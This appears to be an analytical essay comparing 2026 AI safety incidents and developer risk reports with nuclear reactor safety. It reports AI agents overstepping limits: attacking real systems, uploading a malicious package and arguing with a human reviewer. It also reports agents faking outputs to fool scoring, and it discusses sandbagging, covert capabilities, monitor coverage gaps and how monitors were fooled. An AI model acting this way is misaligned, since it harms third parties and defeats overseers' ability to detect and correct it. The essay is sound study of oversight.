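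AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned activity had begun about three days earlier. AISI had no monitor that could check each action during the test and block it.

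The main failure was that AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and, as it admits, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models already trained to behave well.

At AISI, the controls stayed the same while the model changed. The RBMK reactor had a similar problem, because its void coefficient rose as the fuel burned but its shutdown rods stayed the same.

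The results differed by model, although every model faced the same basic controls. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run, out of 35. The five other models took none in 44 runs. These rates are rough, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

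AISI mistakenly gave some agents working on the harder of two simulated networks the instructions for the easier one, which may have made them more likely to break the task's limits. These agents concluded that they could not solve the task within those limits. This resembles the unsolvable tasks at OpenAI, but it is only part of the explanation, because agents also broke the limits in some runs with the right instructions.

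AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is adding finer controls on which parts of the internet an agent can reach. It is also introducing monitors that can block an action as it happens, and checking that each task can be solved within the rules. Most of these are outer controls, as expected, because AISI tests other organisations' models and cannot retrain them.

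### Anthropic: tests that were online by mistake

An outside partner of Anthropic built hacking exercises whose instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error that nobody knew about had left the connection open. In an assessment of the results, Anthropic described four incidents, involving four models and seven runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems.

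In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet it was using as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

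Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real. It continued in most reruns, which suggested that stopping was partly luck.

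Anthropic found the incidents by searching old records, not through an alarm. It found three in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a batch containing a fourth incident, from January 2026, which was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

Nuclear plants test their containment buildings for leaks because a drawing can't prove that a building is sealed. The equivalent test for an AI sandbox would be trying to reach the internet from inside it before each run. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without the usual filters.

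It is also working on the model. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. That is a considerable improvement, but if a developer left the same connection open again, a 30% rate would still make further attacks likely within a few runs.

### Filters that were missing from one route

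Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025, the filters were meant to cover every model that required them, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

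The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged, which left no evidence to reveal the failure. Anthropic did not notice for eleven months, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also notes. The firms that employed the contractors vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these firms before April 2026.

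Anthropic later had another of its models check every message sent through the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 other flagged conversations. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The result is reassuring about that period, but it depends on the checking model's accuracy, because staff read only a small part of what it flagged and nothing it didn't flag.

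The closest reactor counterpart is the American hardened vent, which bypassed the plant's existing filters. Anthropic's filters may have worked well on the traffic they received, but measuring their accuracy would not have revealed that they missed an entire route. The company's February risk report had not considered the contractor platforms, and Anthropic has since corrected the report's rating.

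Anthropic's filters were out of service on one route for about 8,000 hours, while Canada allows a CANDU shutdown system to be out of service for about eight hours a year. Regular tests like those CANDU operators run could reveal such a gap. A developer could use every route to the model to send a harmless message that the filter should block, then check that the filter blocks and records it.

Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that other gaps of this kind existed. An outside tip in April 2026 had already exposed a separate one: a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models for work outside their assignments. For about two weeks, they could reach Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. The route had been open for several weeks when Anthropic learned of the problem, which it then contained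 within 90 minutes.

### When a model's reasoning misleads its monitor

OpenAI's plans rely heavily on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The Hugging Face incident supports this approach, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then continued. A monitor that reads such a sentence does not have to infer the problem from thousands of technical actions.

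But the same type of monitor failed in Anthropic's tests. When the company ran its newer reasoning monitors on the records of its incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had consistently written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and so found no real harm. A monitor that checked only whether the model was sending data to real addresses could not have been misled this way.

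Training could also make the reasoning less informative. OpenAI intends to reward models for how they complete a task and to have monitors read their reasoning. If the reward depends on what the model writes there, the model could learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them. A developer who wants to use both methods has to keep the reward from depending on the reasoning, much as Canadian engineers kept the shutdown system separate from the equipment that regulates the reactor's power.

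A change to a reactor core or an AI model could weaken the controls around it. Burning RBMK fuel for longer would leave the shutdown system with more reactivity to overcome, but the neutron detectors would still show the power rising. A reward that taught a model to hide its shortcuts would make the monitoring itself less reliable.

### What stopped the incidents

People and ordinary security tools did most of the detection. At AISI, general monitoring of network traffic raised the alarm. At Hugging Face, the alarm came from software that looks for unusual activity and uses a language model to sort real signals from noise. Neither tool depended on knowing that an AI model was responsible.

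Human review stopped the malicious code in the AISI case. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer about it. The agent argued with Demir from two accounts, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then confirmed that the code was malicious by running it in his own sandbox and examining it with Claude's help, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI acknowledged that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance, not on a technical barrier.

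| Failure | What exposed it | Time before the alarm or discovery | Response afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents back on the internet | Hugging Face's monitoring, then OpenAI's | 11 days until OpenAI's alert | OpenAI began stopping tests after about 5½ hours |
| AISI's agents acting against real people | General security monitoring | About 3 days | Contained within an hour |
| Anthropic's tests online by mistake | A search of old records | Up to 7 months | The runs had already ended |
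| Contractors' unauthorised access to Claude models | A tip from outside | Several weeks | Contained within 90 minutes |
| Anthropic's missing biological filters | Anthropic's own discovery | 11 months | Restored in April 2026 |

In most of these cases, response took much less time than detection. Faster shutdown would have limited the damage at OpenAI on 19 July, but in almost all the other cases earlier detection would have helped more. The response times of an hour at AISI and 90 minutes at Anthropic are good, but they don't measure how long a model can act unnoticed.

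Filters also hindered the investigation of the attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, but their filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. After the NRX accident, Canadian designers concluded that a shutdown system should not be so sensitive that it frustrates the operators, and a filter that blocks people responding to an attack has a similar fault.

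### What the missing safeguards might have caught

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first account of the breach that it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off for the test. It later tried several of them on the same kind of task or on records of the incident.

The models' tendency to attack computers outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers' models receive. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI also says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

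Anthropic's reasoning monitors failed, but its other results were similar. Its new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. The hacking filters of a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and another filter, built for agents that write software, would have blocked two of them.

These findings suggest that the developers already had tools that could have prevented much of the harm, but did not use them where the models were most dangerous. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence against outer controls in general, much as Chernobyl, with its bad shutdown system, was a poor guide to what good controls could do.

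The hundredfold reduction is less dependable than it looks, because written instructions work only if the model follows them. The RBMK's minimum reactivity margin likewise depended on the crew's obedience. The reviewing model and the filters are better examples of outer controls, because they can block an action whatever the first model does.

OpenAI had also improved its reasoning monitor using what it learned from the breach, and a detector is easier to build for a past attack than for a future one. An alert a day earlier would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June staff received an alert but let the test continue. Greenblatt notes that METR and Redwood Research did not examine how effective the safeguards were, so the estimates are OpenAI's own.

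The agents were not trying very hard to deceive the people in charge. Greenblatt reports that they tried to alter records of their actions and that more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked outputs, mostly simple trials of the method. They were mainly trying to fool the automatic scoring, and the investigators did not see them change the original records. The replays therefore show how the safeguards perform against agents that wrote openly about their plans while no such monitor was watching. The replays are weaker evidence about a model that knows about the monitor and tries to get past it.

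## How the remaining risk of AI models is judged

The owner of a reactor estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, and a regulator decides whether to accept it. In the United States, an AI developer does both. Anthropic has published the most explicit reasoning about remaining risk. Its second Risk Report, dated 14 August 2026, covers the models the company was using on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

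Anthropic separately rates the risks from misaligned models, automated AI research and two classes of chemical and biological weapons. Its assessment of misalignment is the most like a reactor's safety case, because Anthropic lists the routes to harm, breaks the risk into factors and states how much it expects its controls to stop.

### Eight routes to lasting damage

The concern is a model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it to raise the odds of a later catastrophe. Such a model could:

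1. do poor work on safety research in general while appearing to try (AI researchers call this sandbagging)
2. sabotage particular pieces of safety research
3. hide weaknesses in software for a later model to exploit
4. poison the training data of later models
5. copy itself to outside computers and run there on its own
6. keep running inside the company without authorisation
7. undermine research at other large AI developers
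8. undermine decisions in major governments

The threshold for harm is high. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which used essentially the same eight routes, gives the example of a 50% increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. Breaking into one company's servers falls far below that, so a low rating is compatible with the attacks on real companies in 2026.

Routes 1 and 2 would corrupt the research meant to show whether models are safe, and routes 3 and 4 would pass the problem on to the next model. Reactor engineers do not face either risk, because a flawed core cannot alter its own safety report or the design of the next reactor.

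Anthropic also narrowed the scope of its risk reports between February and August. The February report covered models that "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". The August report excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A model's computation now counts as misaligned only if a reasonable person who fully understood it would call it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for the model. The computation must also be able to influence the model's output.

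That leaves out some damage that controls ought to prevent. In one case Anthropic disclosed, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the agents from the missing jobs. As ai.rud.is recounts, Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because no monitor covered that agent.

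When American regulators calculated the value of a filtered vent, they counted accidental failures but not sabotage. Anthropic's analysis leaves out accidental failures instead. A full account of the remaining risk would need to include both, particularly because they can be hard to tell apart afterwards.

### How the factors multiply

Anthropic first divides the total risk into three parts: unintended misalignment that follows one of the eight routes, unintended misalignment that follows some other route, and misalignment that somebody builds in on purpose. It argues that the second risk is low mainly because it looked hard for other routes, and that the third is low because hiding a capable backdoor from its tests would be difficult and few people would want to cause a catastrophe.

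The first part gets most of the attention. Anthropic sorts it by whether the company has reason to think that the misalignment exists (known or unknown) and by how widely it would show. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of situations, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for the tests to miss. For each kind,

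remaining risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nothing stops

This is the reactor formula for a release through the building, with the size of the harm added. The other routes correspond to the bypass.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Will the controls stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Certain, since Anthropic has seen it | Low | Likely |
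| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Likely |

Known misalignment is mostly models breaking rules to finish a task. In an April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model was willing to do this when tasks were hard, and that in rare cases earlier versions actively hid what they were doing. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly raise the risk of very serious harm. The argument about known misalignment therefore relies on the harm being small and on the controls, not on the models being well behaved.

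For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic relies mainly on the first factor. Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe cases, and the company thinks it would have noticed them. When its researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave broadly, the results were easy to see. Anthropic became less confident in that evidence after the attack on Hugging Face.

The division between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is weaker than it looks. As thezvi objects, a model might misbehave only when it is confident nobody is testing it, or when it has a lot to gain. Such a model would pass every test and misbehave in the situations that matter. The RBMK's control rods had a similar fault. They worked well enough in ordinary conditions but could add reactivity when operators had withdrawn nearly all of them.

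### What the controls are credited with

Anthropic's case for its controls has four linked steps: a misaligned model would have to try something harmful many times, many of those attempts would happen where a monitor could see them, the monitor would catch at least one, and staff would then deal with the problem. The company treats routes 5 and 6, in which a model copies itself out or runs in secret, separately because the harm may be irreversible, but it expects to catch those too.

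How many attempts it would take depends on how much of the traffic the monitors check. Anthropic runs two monitors, both Claude models that read records after the event. The table combines the coverage that ai.rud.is reports with a simple calculation, which assumes that the monitor detects every harmful attempt it reads and that the company picks records at random.

| Internal traffic | Share checked | Attempts needed for a 95% chance that the monitor reads one |
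|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning from the most common agent software | All | 1 |
| Actions with a possible real effect, from common coding software | 25% | 11 |
| Other written reasoning with signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently | About 15,000 |

The chain holds well in the first two rows and poorly in the last two. The Anthropic incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during tests occurred on traffic with 0.2% coverage.

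After an attempt has been read, a second stage removes false alarms, because researchers can study only about 50 cases a week. This stage cuts false alarms by a factor of roughly 185, but in two of the categories that Anthropic measured it also threw out most of the real alarms, according to thezvi. A model that keeps trying will still be caught if these losses are random, but it could learn the pattern if there is one.

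The monitors miss some usage entirely. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of these gaps, and that there are simple ways to switch the monitors off. It withheld the details from the public version to keep them out of training data. When it asked its models to guess the system's main weaknesses, they did not name these.

Other controls are meant to block harm as it happens. They include sandboxes, limits on access to model weights, and a Claude model that reviews proposed software changes. Anthropic mostly assumes that a capable model could escape a sandbox, so it does not rely on any one of them.

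Anthropic claims only that the controls are "somewhat likely" to work against pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. This caution is justified, because such misalignment would mean the tests and monitors had already failed once. thezvi rejects even this weaker claim for the same reason.

The monitors resemble the models they watch, which makes the problem worse. Anthropic cites the similarity between its models as evidence that a new one will behave like its predecessors. But if a hidden fault came from the training methods they share, the monitors could have it too. Greater similarity therefore gives more reassurance about the first factor in the formula but makes the third less independent.

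### The claim that supports the others

Much of this depends on Anthropic's first claim, which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Such capabilities would let a model deliberately undermine the tests and monitors that the company relies on. The absence of bad signs is good evidence if the claim is true, but otherwise it may only show that the model hides things well. Anthropic accepts that if this claim is false, many of its other claims would fail too.

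The evidence comes from tests of specific skills, which show that the models are poor at complicated reasoning without writing it down, at keeping incriminating information out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving only on selected occasions. These results are useful because they show what a model can do, and a model has to be quite good at deception to fake being bad at it. They would still be misleading if the model recognised the tests and held back.

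An example with invented numbers shows how much the estimate of remaining risk depends on the claim. Suppose that if the claim is true, the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is 1% and the controls let through 40% of the harm. The remaining risk is then 0.4%. If the claim is false, the tests have probably missed a great deal, so suppose the chance is 20% and the controls let through 90%, which gives 18%. Somebody who is 95% sure of the claim should estimate the risk at about 1.3%, roughly three times as high as if the claim were certain. About 70% of that estimate comes from the 5% chance that the claim is false.

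In other words, the factors look like separate layers but share a cause of failure, as two computer programs at a nuclear plant can.

The best outside evidence on the claim comes from METR, one of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic in February and March 2026, acting as a misbehaving model. METR (2026) reported in June that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that fooling the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time, which had to do most of their planning in writing.

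The monitors were weak by themselves but strong when the attacker had to reason in writing. That supports Anthropic's conclusion about those models, but it also shows that little protection would remain if a later model could plan without writing, or learned to write something other than its actual plan. Training can push a model in that direction. In August, Anthropic disclosed that grading had influenced its models' written reasoning during training, which thezvi says happened quite a lot.

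Outer controls can reasonably rely on a measured limit of the core, as Canada's shutdown systems do. The reactivity that a CANDU reactor gains when it loses coolant changes slowly, and the shutdown rods have a large margin. But an AI model's ability to hide its plans may change with each release, and nobody has measured how much margin the monitors have.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, Anthropic writes that an early safety case may rely heavily on what models cannot do. The company expects this argument to hold only for a time. Models may later carry out much of the research behind the risk assessment, and Anthropic says analysts must then consider that AI systems may have manipulated the key evidence.

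### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In August, it raised its rating for misalignment to "low", citing recent security incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The main reason was the UK AI Security Institute's test in which Mythos 5 acted against real people, though Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts.

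The company added that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating because it was less certain of them. It makes sense to lower confidence in a method after an unwelcome surprise, even if no step in the argument has been refuted. The incidents did not follow any of the eight routes, but they showed that a model could act on the real internet for days before anyone noticed, which is directly relevant to the claim that Anthropic would notice.

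The claim that "very low" was still a defensible rating for the overall risk conflicts with Anthropic's rating of one part of that risk, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". As thezvi points out, a total cannot be lower than one of its parts. He would have been inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

Nobody can settle that disagreement, because the labels have no agreed definitions. American nuclear regulators were very uncertain how often a reactor would need its vent, but anyone could calculate that their estimate had to be wrong by a factor of 12 for a filter to be worth its cost. Nobody can work out from a verbal scale how many more incidents would turn "low" into "medium", or what Anthropic would then have to do.

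Part of the case could be numerical, although misalignment would be hard to quantify and false precision has drawbacks. Anthropic could publish the share of planted attacks that its monitors catch on each kind of traffic, and state in advance what result would change the rating.

A second rating from February also turned out to be too low, because the description of the controls included biological filters that were not in place. Refining the formula would not have revealed this mistake.

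### What METR found

Outsiders have checked some of this work. METR first reviewed an Anthropic report in October 2025 (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR the full and redacted drafts. METR thought the exercise came much closer to rigorous outside scrutiny than earlier efforts, but warned that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

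The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), concerned Claude Opus 4.6. It found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would help in some places. A reviewer without legal powers can still get a document changed. METR examined a version of the report from 11 February, then received a revised one on 3 March, which it expected the public text to resemble.

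METR was harsher about the February Risk Report's section on automated research, in which Anthropic judged there to be a very low risk that its models would do research fast enough to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had given the subject five pages, compared with 45 for sabotage. METR had seen non-public material, so its objection was not simply that outsiders lacked the evidence. It found that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be very low, which does not mean that the risk was high.

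Automated research became harder to judge as the models improved. Under Anthropic's policy, its models reach the threshold for automated research if they could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects the pace of AI progress to double and automation plausibly explains the change. In August Anthropic wrote that its best task-based tests no longer captured improvements in its models. On a newer test, in which a model must find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had once solved, Model 2 succeeded 62.8% of the time and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could replace research staff.

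In October 2026, METR published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review, METR found that the August report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, the company said it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

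All these reviews started from the developer's own argument. METR instead made its own assessment in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It assessed the danger that AI agents inside those companies would start running without authorisation, which is roughly route 6 in Anthropic's list. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing else that mattered to its conclusions.

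An assessment of four companies lets reviewers compare them by one method, as WENRA did with Eastern European reactors. Reviewers also don't have to rely on the developer's choice of threats. But the companies took part voluntarily, and the assessment ended months before the incidents of July. A review of a reactor stays useful for longer because the design changes little for years.

### Who can say no at Anthropic

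Under Anthropic's policy, the company's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development or release may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public mission. WENRA criticised Bulgaria's nuclear regulator because some of its members came from organisations that ran power stations, while at Anthropic the head of the company has the final word.

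There are some checks on that power:

- At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can object anonymously.
- An outside firm reviews roughly once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right.
- If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk that other developers would create anyway, and this plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve.

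Outside review of a report's substance is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, one past the threshold for automated research, and omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic says it has now passed that threshold, so a heavily redacted report on such a model would need a full review. The Trust can also request a review, a power it gained in April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). It had not requested one for the August report when thezvi wrote about that report.

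The conditions for reviewers are fairly strict. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They may publish their disagreements. They get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their verdict can arrive after the decision. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports as more transparent but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

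The policy has also become less demanding in one respect. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". In the current version, it promises certain steps whatever competitors do, and recommends stricter measures for the whole industry that it says it cannot follow alone. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

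Members of Congress can ask questions but have had limited success in getting answers. In a follow-up letter about the attacks during Anthropic's tests, Rep. Casar's office complained that the company had not fully answered whether it could confirm that there were only three incidents (it later found a fourth) or which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

### What the laws and proposals require

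Anthropic itself writes in its policy that third parties should probably determine which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are adequate. Existing rules only partly provide for this.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories themselves define in advance which risks they will accept, with a safety margin, and may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless they cannot find suitable ones or the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models, including by requiring them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

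California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, report serious incidents, and provide the state with summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. The law does not define an acceptable level of risk or give the state power to stop a release. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

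The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Six of the companies that joined it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start before anyone has settled what they should check.

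Three proposals before Congress would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

| | Who decides what risk is acceptable | Outside review | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | In some cases | Anthropic only |
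| EU code and AI Act | The developer, by criteria set in advance | Yes, with exceptions | European Commission |
| SB 53 | The developer | Must disclose how far it used any | None |
| White House accord | The companies, with minimum standards for controls to follow | Auditors | None, as it is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | No binding federal safety standards | Government evaluations | New regulator |
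| MONITOR Act (proposed) | The regulator, by approving each release | Government evaluations | New regulator, before release |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | The regulator, which could also limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies | New regulator |

The MONITOR Act resembles a reactor licence because the developer must get permission first. Under the other arrangements, a government must find a problem before it can intervene, much as American nuclear regulators must justify a change to a plant that is already licensed. The government's task is harder with AI because the developer holds most of the evidence and a new model may replace the old one before an investigation ends.

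A regulator that approves releases would still miss part of the danger, because developers use their models internally first and most of Anthropic's eight routes begin with that use. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators might see such problems earlier, but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic was heavily using both Model 2 and Mythos 5 within six months of a report in which the most capable model covered was Opus 4.6.

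### Comparison, cost and limited use

Anthropic's reasoning contains versions of all three tests that governments applied to flawed reactors. The company estimates its models' marginal risk, the amount they add to a danger that would exist anyway, by comparing them with other developers' models. WENRA also made comparisons, but it measured weak plants against good Western practice. In a marginal comparison, a developer's contribution looks smaller when its competitors are more dangerous. Every leading company could use this comparison at the same time to justify continuing.

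Anthropic tries to limit this by promising to state the absolute risk as well. It also promises that, if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This second promise is reasonable, but it binds the company mainly when delay would hurt it least.

On cost, Anthropic concluded in February that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It counted as benefits that a company at the frontier can deploy AI for good purposes, make safety measures practical for others, and inform the public. These benefits may be real, but they would count in favor of almost any model that keeps Anthropic at the frontier, so they help little in deciding whether a particular model is too risky. Anthropic could instead weigh the cost and benefit of a single control, as American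 regulators did for vents. For example, it could assess raising the share of traffic that its monitors check from 0.2% to 25%.

AI developers have acted most like reactor operators in limiting use. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to invited partners because of the model's hacking ability. It released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that block more requests, so the controls around the model determined who could use it.

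Anthropic kept Model 2 inside the company and first tried it in places with better controls. The review before that step was much shorter than the one before a public release, and most of its evidence came from earlier versions of the model. Keeping a model in-house prevents outsiders from misusing it, but gives it access to the research, software and training data that the first four routes involve. For misalignment, the equivalent of running a reactor at low power would be restricting what the model can access inside the company, starting with the systems that train and monitor its successors.
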